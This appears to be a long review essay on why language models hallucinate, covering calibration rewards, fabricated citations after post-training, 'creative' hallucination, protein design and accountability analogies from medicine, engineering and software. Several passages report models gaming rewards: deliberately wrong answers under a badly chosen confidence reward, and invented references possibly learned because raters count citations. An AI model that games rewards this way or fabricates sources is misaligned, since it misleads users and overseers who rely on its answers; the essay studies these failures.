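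The result for factual training is also strange. After the researchers trained Gemma on the entire dataset, its score fell by about half, to 8.5%, even though the test questions must have been largely the same as those it had trained on. Models can memorise facts much better than that, so something probably went wrong in the training or the scoring. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that other settings might have reduced the drop, and they ran each condition only once.

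Even a flawless version of the experiment wouldn't support their conclusion, just as a spell-checker that removes a typist's errors doesn't show that the typist could never learn to spell. The oracle does show that an outside check can block unsupported claims in fields where someone maintains a good record, which is useful to anyone deploying a model there. Researchers have to change the training incentives to learn what effect they can have.

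### Whether a model's uncertainty leaves a usable trace

GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining, which is evidence against the idea that a transformer's probabilities reflect only how familiar the wording is. Its calibration got worse with reinforcement learning, although the architecture stayed the same.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested the incentive directly by starting twice from the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and changing the reward. One copy earned a point for each correct answer and nothing otherwise. The other also had to state its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1, and its reward was

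1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if it states a confidence of 0.6, and 0.20 if it states 1. In general, a model scores highest by stating its true probability of being right, p, which gives an average score of p². Since p² rises with p, choosing the answer most likely to be right also raises its average score.

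They trained both copies on HotpotQA, a set of questions that come with paragraphs to read, after removing some of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They then tested them on HotpotQA and six other question sets. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success.

| Reward | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | Other tests: right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
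| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated miscalibration on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Prompting helped much less: when the researchers asked the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence score, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

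A model that is right 62% of the time could be well calibrated by stating 62% confidence in every answer, but that wouldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A measure called AUROC tests this distinction. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On HotpotQA, the stated confidence of the model trained only for correctness scored 0.50, while the average probability it gave to the words of its answer scored 0.72. The model's probabilities therefore carried information about its errors that its stated confidence left out. With the confidence reward, stated confidence scored 0.69.

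The trace is weaker on the other six tests, where the word probabilities scored 0.60, and in a separate experiment on mathematics, where they scored only 0.52. Damani and colleagues also report that even after the new training, a model may give high confidence to several contradictory answers. So Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that these signals are an unreliable guide to truth, but wrong that they have nothing to do with it. *CalibraRL* (2026), a method for teaching models to answer from supplied documents or abstain, already uses the average word probability as its measure of confidence.

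### Why some attempts to change the incentives fail

A reward for honest confidence can lead a model to answer wrongly on purpose if its designers choose the wrong formula. Under Damani's reward, which uses a squared penalty, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0, and an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.25 on average. With a logarithmic penalty, the deliberately wrong answer still scores 0, but the honest one averages about −0.19. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and show that it can happen on practical datasets.

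They also prove that combining the scores Kalai and colleagues propose across a range of confidence targets gives a reward without this flaw. Damani's formula is one such combination and gives more weight to the lower targets. The proposals for stating a confidence and for following a confidence target therefore use the same incentive.

The most direct test of confidence targets at first seemed to support the sceptics. Researchers put a target in each prompt and penalised errors more heavily at higher targets, but the model guessed about equally often at every target. Some blamed the difficulty of learning many targets at once, and others argued that a single model couldn't serve every target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the problem to the training method, which compares several attempts at the same question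 and rescales their rewards to a standard spread. Suppose half of the attempts are wrong and half abstain. An error scores −1 with a target of 0.5 and −9 with a target of 0.9. After rescaling, an error counts as −1 and abstaining counts as +1 in both cases, so the larger penalty had almost no effect on training.

He and colleagues dropped the rescaling and kept the largest penalties from dominating the training. They then trained one model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The incentive account predicts this result, and the model, a transformer, achieved it without an external checker. But 81% is still below the prompt's 90% target, so the model remained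 overconfident.

This also makes failed experiments harder to interpret. When a reward doesn't change a model's behavior, the model may be unable to respond to it or may never have received it during training.

### Fake citations before and after post-training

If incentives cause hallucination, it should get worse as developers train a base model into an assistant. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this in November 2026, with predictions registered in advance. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. An answer with invented references looks well sourced to anyone who doesn't check them, so training that favours well-sourced answers might teach a model to invent references.

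Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve open models, made up of three base models and three later training stages of each. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about real but obscure ones, and a third had no genuine source. On the questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the final stage. The architecture stayed the same within each family, so it can't explain the rise.

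The prompt mattered too. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the fabrication rate rose from 34% to 74% in post-trained models but fell from 9% to under 1% in base models. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

However, base models aren't more honest. They rarely cite anything. One included a citation in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for its final version. A fourth base model that Naboulsi added later, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated citations in 48% of its answers without the request and 72% with it.

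The evidence that rewards are responsible is weaker than the evidence that post-training in general is. Most of the rise in fabrication had already happened after supervised fine-tuning, when models learn to imitate example answers but aren't yet rewarded for preferred ones. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most for obscure works, where he thought the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it didn't. Models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply sources they don't have. Naboulsi answers the question in his title with "possibly, but not proven".

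He did show that a careless reward could favour the behaviour. A simple program that scored answers only on the surface features of their citations rated the final models' answers above the base models' in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%, close to chance. The program was in effect counting citations, which a hurried human rater might also do.

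Naboulsi also tested whether the internal activity of one of the models, which had 8 billion parameters, differed between real and fabricated citations. He trained a simple classifier on this activity while the model processed its own citations, then tested the classifier on citations from other questions. It scored an AUROC of 0.89. Ackermann and Emanuilov say in *Incentives or Ontology?* that factual and fictional continuations are "structurally indistinguishable" to a transformer, but this result shows that the claim is false for citations in this model. A classifier trained on general true and false statements scored only 0.43 on the same citations, no better than chance. The model therefore seems to carry a signal specific to citations rather than a general signal of truth, and nothing shows that it uses this signal when it writes.

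These figures contain some measurement error. A language model judged most of the citations, and in a check sample, about a fifth of those it called fabricated were real. Naboulsi labelled that sample by himself. He did not test any closed commercial models.

### Wrong answers that sound like right ones

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in a version with the key reference removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A sensible reply to the second version is to ask which chief the user means.

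When questions were incomplete, the models asked for clarification or declined in 34% of cases and answered the rest. Among the questions they answered, their error rate was 39% for complete questions and 52% for incomplete ones. The models mentioned the missing information or stated their assumptions in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might", but about 89% of the right answers had none either. Guessing from the wording whether an answer was wrong would be only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). "Confidence" here mostly means the absence of hedging, since only 2% of the wrong answers used words like "definitely". The instructions asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

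Both explanations are consistent with this result. If transformers have no internal signal for missing knowledge, their wording can't reflect one, and if training rewards guessing, models will learn to state guesses plainly. The study can't show which explanation is right because it didn't measure any internal signal (the service that ran the models returned no word probabilities). Such a signal can exist without showing up in a model's wording. Damani's model trained only for correctness had informative word probabilities, but its stated confidence was useless. However, the models in this study asked for clarification about a third of the time, which counts against the claim that a transformer always fills the gap.

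### What the differences between similar models imply

All five models in Sadi and colleagues' study were worse at specialist questions than at general ones, and the gap was similar for each, between 21 and 25 percentage points. Their hedging varied much more. Gemma 3 27B gave 81% of its wrong answers without a hedge, and its successor from the same developer, Gemma 4 31B, gave 61%. This is roughly the pattern to expect if finite training data determine where models are ignorant and later training determines how they express it. (Over half of the "specialist" questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, so obscurity can't be the whole reason for the gap.)

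Hallucination rates differ more between some commercial models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1. Their developers don't publish full designs, so architecture could account for some of that difference. The comparisons by Damani and Naboulsi separate the two causes better, because each starts from the same network and changes only the training. They show that one architecture can allow a wide range of behaviour, and that how often a model bluffs depends in large part on how developers train it.

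The accounts are more compatible than the papers suggest. When DeepSeek-V3 gave false birthdays for Adam Kalai, the limits of its training data could explain why it lacked the correct date. Its lack of access to the world explains why it couldn't find the date, which a search tool or a register would have helped it do. Training and grading most likely explain why it gave a date instead of declining to answer.

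Better incentives would still leave some confident errors. The model in He's study missed its 90% target, and Damani's was much less well calibrated on unfamiliar tests than on the one it was trained for. The transformer architecture may cause some of these remaining errors, but so may the small size of the models in these experiments or the training methods, which are still new. Nobody has yet trained a different architecture with the same data and rewards to separate these causes.

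## Whether some invented output is worth keeping

Better training can make a model present guesses as facts less often, but some people worry that it would also make the model less inventive. They see hallucination as a feature that people would miss. Bown, who writes about machines that make art and music, discusses Sam Altman's well-known version of this view in *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had called hallucinations a good thing because GPT's strength was its creativity.

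The argument for this is that a model that could only repeat its training text would never invent a falsehood, but it would never produce a new idea either. Both come from combining patterns in ways the text never did, so suppressing the false combinations would also suppress some good ones. It's hard to deny that the two have a common origin, but that doesn't settle whether developers can reduce the falsehoods without losing the new ideas. Researchers have started to test this.

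### Whether accuracy costs creativity

The best evidence for a trade-off comes from *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (Glazer, Orgad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers set one part of the network at a time to its average output in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to see which parts mattered most for writing original stories. They then did the same to the ten most important parts while the models answered factual questions. Several of these changes raised accuracy far more than changes to randomly chosen parts did. For example, when asked which country held the 2006 football World Cup, Qwen originally answered "Italy", which won the tournament. It correctly named Germany, the host, after the researchers set one part of the network to its average output.

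They also measured how a model's internal activity differed between unconventional stories and ordinary ones. Adding this difference to the model's activity pushes it towards creative writing, and subtracting it pushes it away. One of the two models gave these results, and the other showed the same pattern:

| Push | Trivia questions right | Surprise score of stories |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly away from creativity | 50.0% | 0.058 |
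| None | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| Strongly towards creativity | 33.8% | 0.083 |

(The surprise score measures how much the meaning changes from one sentence to the next, so a story might score well just by rambling.)

Glazer and colleagues' conclusion that reducing hallucinations by acting on these parts will also reduce creativity holds only if the same setting has to serve every task. A developer who used the bottom row's setting for stories and the top row's for trivia would get more surprising stories and more accurate answers than the unmodified model gives. Glazer and colleagues also suggest designs that separate creative and factual modes. The World Cup error did not come from the limits of finite experience, because the model could already produce the right answer.

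Other evidence suggests that the trade-off isn't fixed. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected methods for reducing hallucination to make models less creative. They tested three such methods on models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. In the first, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. This made most models more creative. Two Llama models wrote stories with 5–8% more varied wording, and the smallest model used up to 12.5% more programming techniques that no human solution had used. The second method gives more weight to words that become more likely in the later layers of the network, and it slightly reduced creativity. The third, which gives the model reference documents, made little difference to programming, the only task they tried it on.

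Banerjee and colleagues measured creativity but not how many false statements each method removed, so their results can't show how much creativity, if any, is lost by improving accuracy. Still, it's striking that having a model check its own draft increased the variety of its ideas.

### A benchmark for "intelligent" hallucinations

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) go further in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* and propose that some hallucinations are valuable in themselves. Their benchmark, HIC-Bench, sets 100 tasks in ten scientific fields. One asks for a transport technology that uses quantum levitation to reduce traffic congestion. Each model gives ten short answers to every task. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, then score the answers from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility and value. (Both judges are also contestants.)

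An answer counts as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scores at least 4 for originality, at least 4 for value and at least 3 for feasibility. It counts as "defective" if it contains factual or logical errors, violates scientific principles or misses the point of the task. The remaining answers are neutral. If I is the share of intelligent answers and D the share of defective ones, the overall score is

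0.6 × I + 0.4 × (1 − I − D).

Yang and colleagues compared several prompts, including a strict one that required feasibility, novelty, value and logical rigour, and a relaxed one that required only novelty and value.

| Model | Intelligent: strict | Intelligent: relaxed | Defective: strict | Defective: relaxed | Score: strict | Score: relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6% | 71.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 50.0% | 54.1% |
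| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% | 22.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 41.4% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 18.6% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 41.4% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.0% | 10.4% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.9% | 8.3% | 5.0% | 2.6% | 38.6% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.2% | 6.3% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 37.6% | 39.5% |

With the relaxed prompt, every model gave more answers that were intelligent and fewer that were defective, so one kind can increase while the other decreases. Adding reference material to the strict prompt reduced both kinds.

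The weights are a value judgement, much like a confidence target. A neutral answer scores 0.4 and an intelligent one 0.6. Replacing a neutral answer with a bold one that will be either intelligent or defective raises a model's score on average only if the bold answer has more than a two-thirds chance of being intelligent. A model that gave only neutral answers would score 40%, higher than two of the six models under the strict prompt. Yang and colleagues also try weights of 0.9 for intelligent answers and 0.1 for neutral ones, which lower the required chance to one in nine. With those weights reversed, even an answer that was certain to be intelligent would score less than a neutral one.

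A bigger problem is that an "intelligent hallucination" doesn't have to be false. One example proposes quantum levitation grids in roads so that vehicles with superconducting plates can hover. The reviewers called this creative but not fully realistic with current technology. They may be right, but the task asked for a novel design and the model supplied one. A requested proposal is no more a hallucination than a short story is, unless it makes false claims about what exists or works today.

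The "defective" category has a similar problem. One answer to the same task was to work with local governments on regulations and land use, which was irrelevant but not false. So HIC-Bench mostly measures the quality of design proposals, and it can't show that false statements are valuable.

Human reviewers checked 600 of the answers and largely agreed with the automatic labels. They agreed with about 85% of the judges' "intelligent" labels. But the reviewers applied the same definitions as the judges, and they didn't build anything as part of the check. Yang and colleagues sensibly warn that users shouldn't take even an intelligent hallucination for fact.

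### Proteins that networks "hallucinate"

Yang and colleagues cite protein design as an example of useful hallucination, and it is a much stronger one. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and a neural network can predict the shape from the sequence. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021) ran such a network in reverse:

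1. They started with a random sequence of 100 amino acids. The network's prediction for it was a blur, because random chains hardly ever fold into a definite shape.
2. A program changed one amino acid at random and ran the network again.
3. It kept changes that made the prediction sharper, and rejected most of the others.
4. After about 20,000 steps, the prediction was usually at least as sharp as for a natural protein.

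This gave them 2,000 new sequences that were very unlike natural ones. They tried to make 129 of the proteins in bacteria. Of these, 27 came out in a usable form, and their measurements fitted the predicted shapes. The researchers worked out the detailed structures of three, and all three closely matched the designs.

The word "hallucination" came from work on images. Programs such as Google's DeepDream can adjust a picture until a network trained to recognise faces responds strongly to it. People call the result a hallucination because it shows no actual face. A hallucinated protein is likewise a new design, and nobody presents it as a protein found in nature. The only factual claim is a prediction that the sequence will fold into a certain shape, which the laboratory tests before anyone relies on it. About four in five of the designs failed at the first stage, and these failures used up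 time and materials but misled nobody.

The laboratory tests are essential because a network's confidence can be badly wrong. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) used the prediction network AlphaFold2 to design proteins that join into symmetric groups. They tested 150 designs that the network had rated highly, and virtually all failed. They suspected that their search had found sequences that exploited flaws in the network instead of ones that would fold.

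The researchers kept the shapes but used a second network to generate new sequences for them. A third network, not used in the search, gave low confidence to most of the original sequences and high confidence to almost all the new ones. Of 96 new designs, bacteria produced 71 in large amounts, and at least 21 formed groups with the intended number of parts.

AlphaFold2's confidence was a poor test of the original designs because the search was designed to maximise it. A chatbot that rates its own ideas could easily have a similar problem. Protein designers now treat maximising the confidence score as a known risk. *De novo design of high-affinity binders of bioactive helical peptides* mentions it as a possible hazard of the method, and *Stable de novo protein design via joint conformational landscape and sequence optimization* reports stability measurements for 20,668 sequences.

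### Requested, labelled and checkable

Bown argues that creativity requires evaluating ideas as well as generating them. People who are brainstorming hold back criticism and aim for quantity, but someone sorts through the ideas later. Bown also points out that people can imagine things freely without mistaking them for facts. Language models are good at generating ideas and can comment on them, but in Bown's view the user has to make the final judgement. A user who doesn't know that a model invented its answer has no reason to make that judgement.

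Invention is therefore acceptable if someone asked for it, it is clearly labeled as invention, and someone can check any claims in it before people rely on them. Hallucinated proteins meet all three conditions. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis did too, because Lean checked every step. A short story needs only a request and a label, since readers don't rely on its events being true.

Bown's example of a hallucination fails this test. Bown asked GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing that begins "Development and the". It answered "Development and the Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?", but the part after the colon is the title of a different paper. This would have been a rather good suggestion for a new title, but Bown had asked for the real one, and the reply didn't indicate which half was invented.

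Invented output may not be worth keeping even when users asked for invention. Bown describes a supermarket app that invented recipes from the items in a customer's basket. One of them, an "aromatic water mix", would have produced chlorine gas, and the app recommended it as a refreshing drink. Customers wanted new recipes, so the invention was fine. But the claim that people could drink the result was false, and few customers would have known enough chemistry to check it. The supermarket could probably have prevented this by limiting the app to edible ingredients.

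Karpowicz also separates imagination from factual error. He suggests that "imagination" might be a better name for hallucination, but his theorems are about excess confidence inside a model, and he says they don't establish whether that confidence is part of imagination. He treats a creative task as a deliberate decision to let the model go further beyond its evidence than usual.

For safety, Karpowicz proposes "bounded creativity", which allows a new statement only if it follows from approved evidence by approved reasoning. This would suit a contract summary but is too narrow for protein design, because the existing evidence didn't establish that the new sequences would fold. The researchers had to go beyond the evidence and then find out in the laboratory which guesses were wrong.

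### Whether usefulness excuses false statements

Perhaps the best remaining argument for tolerating false statements is that scientists have made some discoveries by accident. A false claim probably does sometimes lead someone to a good idea that they would never have thought to ask for. But if the same claim were labeled as a guess, the reader would get the same idea and also know to test it.

To show that the false confidence itself is useful, researchers could give two groups of scientists the same invented claims, labelled as guesses for one group and stated as facts for the other. They could compare what each group discovered and how much time it wasted. Glazer, Banerjee, Yang and their colleagues didn't test anything like this. Without such evidence, the usefulness of invention is a good reason to let people ask for it but doesn't justify giving false statements to people who asked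 for facts.

Some tasks need both invention and accuracy in the same answer. A biologist might ask for three new hypotheses about a disease and real published papers relevant to each. If the results from Glazer's two small models hold for larger ones, putting the whole model into a creative mode could produce better hypotheses but also more false references. A developer could avoid the false references by having the model write the hypotheses first and then search for papers, and having a program check each reference against a library catalogue.

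## How medicine, engineering and software treated unavoidable error

Checking references against a catalogue would catch most invented ones, but some errors get past any check, and people have to decide how to treat them. Doctors, engineers and programmers were arguing about this decades before chatbots existed. In each field, someone claimed that error was built into the work, and others drew conclusions about blame, compensation or which systems to build at all. Those conclusions differ widely, and some are much stricter than simply tolerating error.

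### Medicine and the particular patient

In *Toward a theory of medical fallibility* (1975), the philosophers Gorovitz and MacIntyre challenged the usual view that medical error has only two sources: ignorance of facts that medical science hasn't yet discovered, and negligence or ill will by a doctor who fails to use what medicine does know. On that view, a careful doctor with complete scientific knowledge would never be wrong.

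Gorovitz and MacIntyre added a third source of error, which they called necessary fallibility. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in a hot oven will melt, because ice cubes hardly differ in ways that matter. But every hurricane is different, and responds to melting icebergs, deep-sea temperatures and much else. Even a forecaster who knew every law of physics would also need a complete description of the polar ice and the Gulf Stream, which the hurricane itself affects, and only an omniscient forecaster could have one. Patients also differ in their histories and surroundings, so medical generalisations about them hold only "characteristically and for the most part", and a doctor can apply the best of them correctly and still do harm.

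One of their examples is smallpox vaccination, which they say caused a dangerous reaction in about one person in 1,200. Vaccinating a million people would therefore cause over 800 such reactions, even if every nurse followed the instructions.

They conclude that "injury is no proof of culpability" and that malpractice means breaking the rules of good practice, whatever happens to the patient. On this view, a surgeon who skips an essential check has committed malpractice even if the patient recovers. They want the profession itself to find and punish violations, with penalties ranging from a private word to the loss of a licence.

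Whether an injured patient should receive money is a separate question, and Gorovitz and MacIntyre describe two policies without choosing between them. A health system could treat injuries as a running cost, like drugs that a hospital spills or lets expire, and pay for the care of everyone it hurts. Or it could treat blameless injuries like natural disasters, which people should insure themselves against, and pay only the victims of negligence or deliberate harm. The case for paying everyone is clearest for vaccination, because planners know beforehand that some people will be hurt and can budget for it.

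They also wanted doctors to keep full records of their mistakes, since nobody can tell how much error is unavoidable without counting mistakes. British horse-racing journalism was the only profession they knew of that fully published its failed predictions.

Other writers disagreed with parts of this. Minogue (1982), in *Error, Malpractice, and the Problem of Universals*, objected that tracing medical error to induction, or reasoning from past cases to new ones, has counterintuitive consequences. Minogue instead looked for its source in the problem of universals, the question of how general terms apply to individual things. Furrow (1981), in *Iatrogenesis and Medical Error*, made a more practical case for holding doctors to account, using studies of injuries caused by hospital treatment to argue that malpractice suits may do some good.

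The vaccination example also has a problem. Gorovitz and MacIntyre say there must be reasons why some people react badly, but nobody knows them. That sounds like ordinary ignorance, one of the two sources of error they started with. Doctors did know some of the reasons, and avoided vaccinating people with eczema because they were at higher risk. Whenever researchers find another risk factor, some errors that seemed necessary become avoidable. The theory makes it very plausible that some error will always remain, but it can't show that a particular error is unavoidable.

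Much of this applies to language models, which are also asked for facts about particulars, such as Adam Kalai's birthday or the load limit of an old lift. The idea of malpractice without injury also fits a definition of hallucination that includes unsupported answers. Under that definition, a guess at a load limit is a hallucination even if it turns out to be correct.

But a doctor often has to make a judgement, because leaving a sick patient untreated is also a decision and may be the worst one. A chatbot that doesn't have the load limit can usually decline to give one without causing much harm. Gorovitz and MacIntyre also have in mind a doctor who has looked into the patient's individual circumstances before deciding. A chatbot that gives a load limit without access to the certificate is more like a doctor who prescribes without asking about the patient.

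The other big difference is scale. A doctor who misremembers a dose endangers only their own patients, and a pharmacist or colleague may well remember it correctly. A widely used model that has learned the wrong dose can give it to everyone who asks, and asking the same model for a second opinion may produce the same mistake.

This makes the developer of a model more like the planner of a vaccination programme than like a doctor. Suppose a model answers 10 million medical questions a month, and tests on similar questions show that 0.1% of its answers are dangerously wrong. The developer can't tell which users will get those answers but should expect about 10,000 a month. A doctor can sometimes truthfully say that nobody could have foreseen a patient's reaction, but the developer can predict the total number of dangerous answers quite well, and can reduce it before release or set money aside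 for the people those answers harm. Scale also helps, because correcting one model corrects the answer for all its users, while doctors have to learn from a mistake one by one.

### Engineering and the normal accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow went further and concluded that people should give up some technologies. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and published it in 1984 in the book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow's encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, explains that two properties together make a system prone to accidents that nobody can design away:

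- Interactive complexity means that parts of the system can affect one another in ways that its designers didn't anticipate and its operators can't quickly understand.
- Tight coupling means that the system has little slack, so a failure in one part spreads before anyone can stop it.

| | Simple interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |
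| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |

A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a teacher is absent, someone else can take the class. A dam is tightly coupled and can fail disastrously, but it is simple enough that people can understand why it failed. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, four failures occurred at once. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together they produced readings that were correct yet misleading. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made matters worse, and over half of the reactor core melted.

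Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable property of the system, even if rare. He doesn't conclude that people should accept them. If a system could kill hundreds of people at once and greater effort can't make it safe, he thinks people should abandon it, scale it back sharply, or redesign it with simpler interactions and more slack. Such redesigns can be expensive. He notes that Canadian reactors are reportedly safer than American ones but much less efficient.

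Perrow also puts very few accidents in this category. Far more often, a single component fails in a way someone could have prevented. The Bhopal chemical leak, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill all followed large mistakes by designers, managers and workers, and he calls them "clearly avoidable". He argues that preventable accidents keep happening because companies push for more production, investigators blame the lowest-ranking operators instead of the design, and the public bears much of the cost. So even Perrow, the best-known theorist of unavoidable accidents, would want to examine a company's conduct before accepting that its accident was unavoidable.

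Researchers on high-reliability organisations, including Karlene Roberts and Todd La Porte, replied that some organisations, such as those running aircraft carriers and air traffic control, have very few serious accidents even though their operations are complex and tightly coupled. They credited thorough training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level. Perrow cites Scott Sagan, who tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Training there was ineffective, and people often failed to learn from accidents because their organisations had other interests to protect.

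A good safety record can't easily settle this dispute. An excellent organisation could go thirty years without a disaster, but so could a system whose rare accident hasn't happened yet. The two theories also agree on more than the dispute suggests, since good training could make an accident much rarer without making it impossible.

A false birthday comes from one component, the model, giving a bad output. It isn't a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because that requires an unexpected combination of failures. His theory is more useful for thinking about what people connect to a model. If a caretaker reads the chatbot's figure for a lift and can still look at the plate, the coupling is loose. If the property company lets the chatbot's answer set the lift's overload cut-out directly, the coupling is tight, and the same error becomes much more dangerous. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, an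 American health agency's summary of Perrow's book, describes many health care organisations as complex but only hospitals as tightly coupled.

According to the publisher's description of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argues that extra precautions add complexity and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the disaster. If the property company added a second model to filter out false load limits, caretakers might stop reading the plates, and any error that got past the filter would be more likely to hurt someone. The company can still use a filter, but it should test how people behave once the filter is installed.

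Hallucinations differ from nuclear plant accidents in how often they happen. Perrow wrote about catastrophes so rare that engineers have few cases to study. Hallucinations are common and mostly minor, so developers can measure them on thousands of test questions and see whether a change helps. This suits the high-reliability approach of learning from small mistakes. However, that approach relies on trained staff who watch for trouble, and most chatbot users have no such training.

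A dangerous system is also easier to give up when it has many separate uses, because its operator can drop only the dangerous ones. A property company can stop its chatbot from answering questions about load limits and still let it give out the lobby's opening hours, whereas a country can't give up only the dangerous part of a nuclear reactor.

### Software and the inevitable bug

Programmers have long said that every large program contains bugs. Helen Nissenbaum, who studies the ethics of technology, examined what follows from this in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She feared that as computers took over important tasks, more and more harm would occur for which nobody answered. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a team that includes Nissenbaum, restate her four barriers to accountability and apply them to machine learning:

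- **Many hands.** So many people and companies contribute to a system that it is hard to find out whose fault a failure was.
- **Bugs.** Developers treat errors in software as a natural hazard that nobody could have prevented.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine, which can't bear moral blame. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies claim strong property rights over software while their licence terms deny responsibility for the harm it does.

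The Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, shows that manufacturers can limit the harm from software bugs even if some bugs are inevitable. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known cases between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave people massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. One of the software faults also existed in an earlier model, the Therac-20, but that machine had separate hardware that blocked the overdose. The manufacturer could have kept this hardware protection in the Therac-25, even if it could not have found every bug.

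Nissenbaum could therefore accept that large programs always have bugs and still reject the inference that nobody is responsible for what a particular bug does. She complained that people had come to see bugs as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable".

Nissenbaum proposed a standard of care for software, which would help distinguish failures caused by poor work from those that happen despite good work. She also wanted to keep accountability separate from liability. Cooper and colleagues explain that an accountable party steps forward to answer for a harm, while a liable party compensates the victim. Nissenbaum's best-known proposal was strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm from a defective product even if nobody proves that the producer was careless.

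Strict liability, like the medical policy of compensating every injured patient, does not require proof of fault. But the medical policy spreads the cost across the whole health system, while strict liability puts it on a company that can reduce the number of errors. Cooper and colleagues support strict liability for this reason, arguing that it moves the "bad luck" from victims to those best placed to prevent the harm and gives them a motive to take extraordinary care.

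### From bugs to statistical error

Cooper and colleagues think machine learning has strengthened the excuse. In 1996 it might have been obvious that someone who blamed a bug was dodging responsibility. But a system that learns from data does make statistical errors, and many experts would call these a feature of the method. Writing in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Cooper and colleagues anticipated the proposal to treat hallucination as a structural feature.

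If a program for detecting skin cancer is 94% accurate, both in testing and in use, about 600 of every 10,000 results will be wrong. Its developers can answer a complaint about any of these errors by pointing out that the program performs as promised. If someone rejects that answer, they can call the error a bug. Neither reply explains why 94% was good enough or why nobody checked the doubtful cases. The error rate partly results from people's choices about the data, the model and when to stop improving it.

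Northpointe has already used a mathematical limit in this way. When journalists reported that its risk-assessment tool was biased, the company replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to a measure that showed no bias. Some of these definitions do conflict in most real cases, but someone still had to choose which one the tool should meet.

What counts as inevitable also changes. Cooper and colleagues note that a new debugging tool can turn an error that used to be excusable into a sign of sloppy work. Many researchers developed training methods to reduce unfair discrimination by algorithms instead of dismissing it as an unavoidable result of biased data, and people came to expect more of developers. Falling hallucination rates could raise expectations of chatbot developers in the same way.

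Untangled's *AI isn't 'hallucinating.' We are*, a newsletter essay from 2023, applies Nissenbaum's barriers to chatbots. When a journalist asked Google's Bard for facts about the gay rights movement, it answered that Pete Buttigieg had been elected president in 2020. The essay argues that this was normal behaviour for a program that predicts likely words, and that calling it a hallucination makes it sound like an aberration and draws attention away from the people who built the program. The view that such errors are normal is close to Bowen Xu's descriptive claim, but the essay uses it to argue for more accountability. If false statements are a normal product of the method, developers can hardly say that they didn't foresee them.

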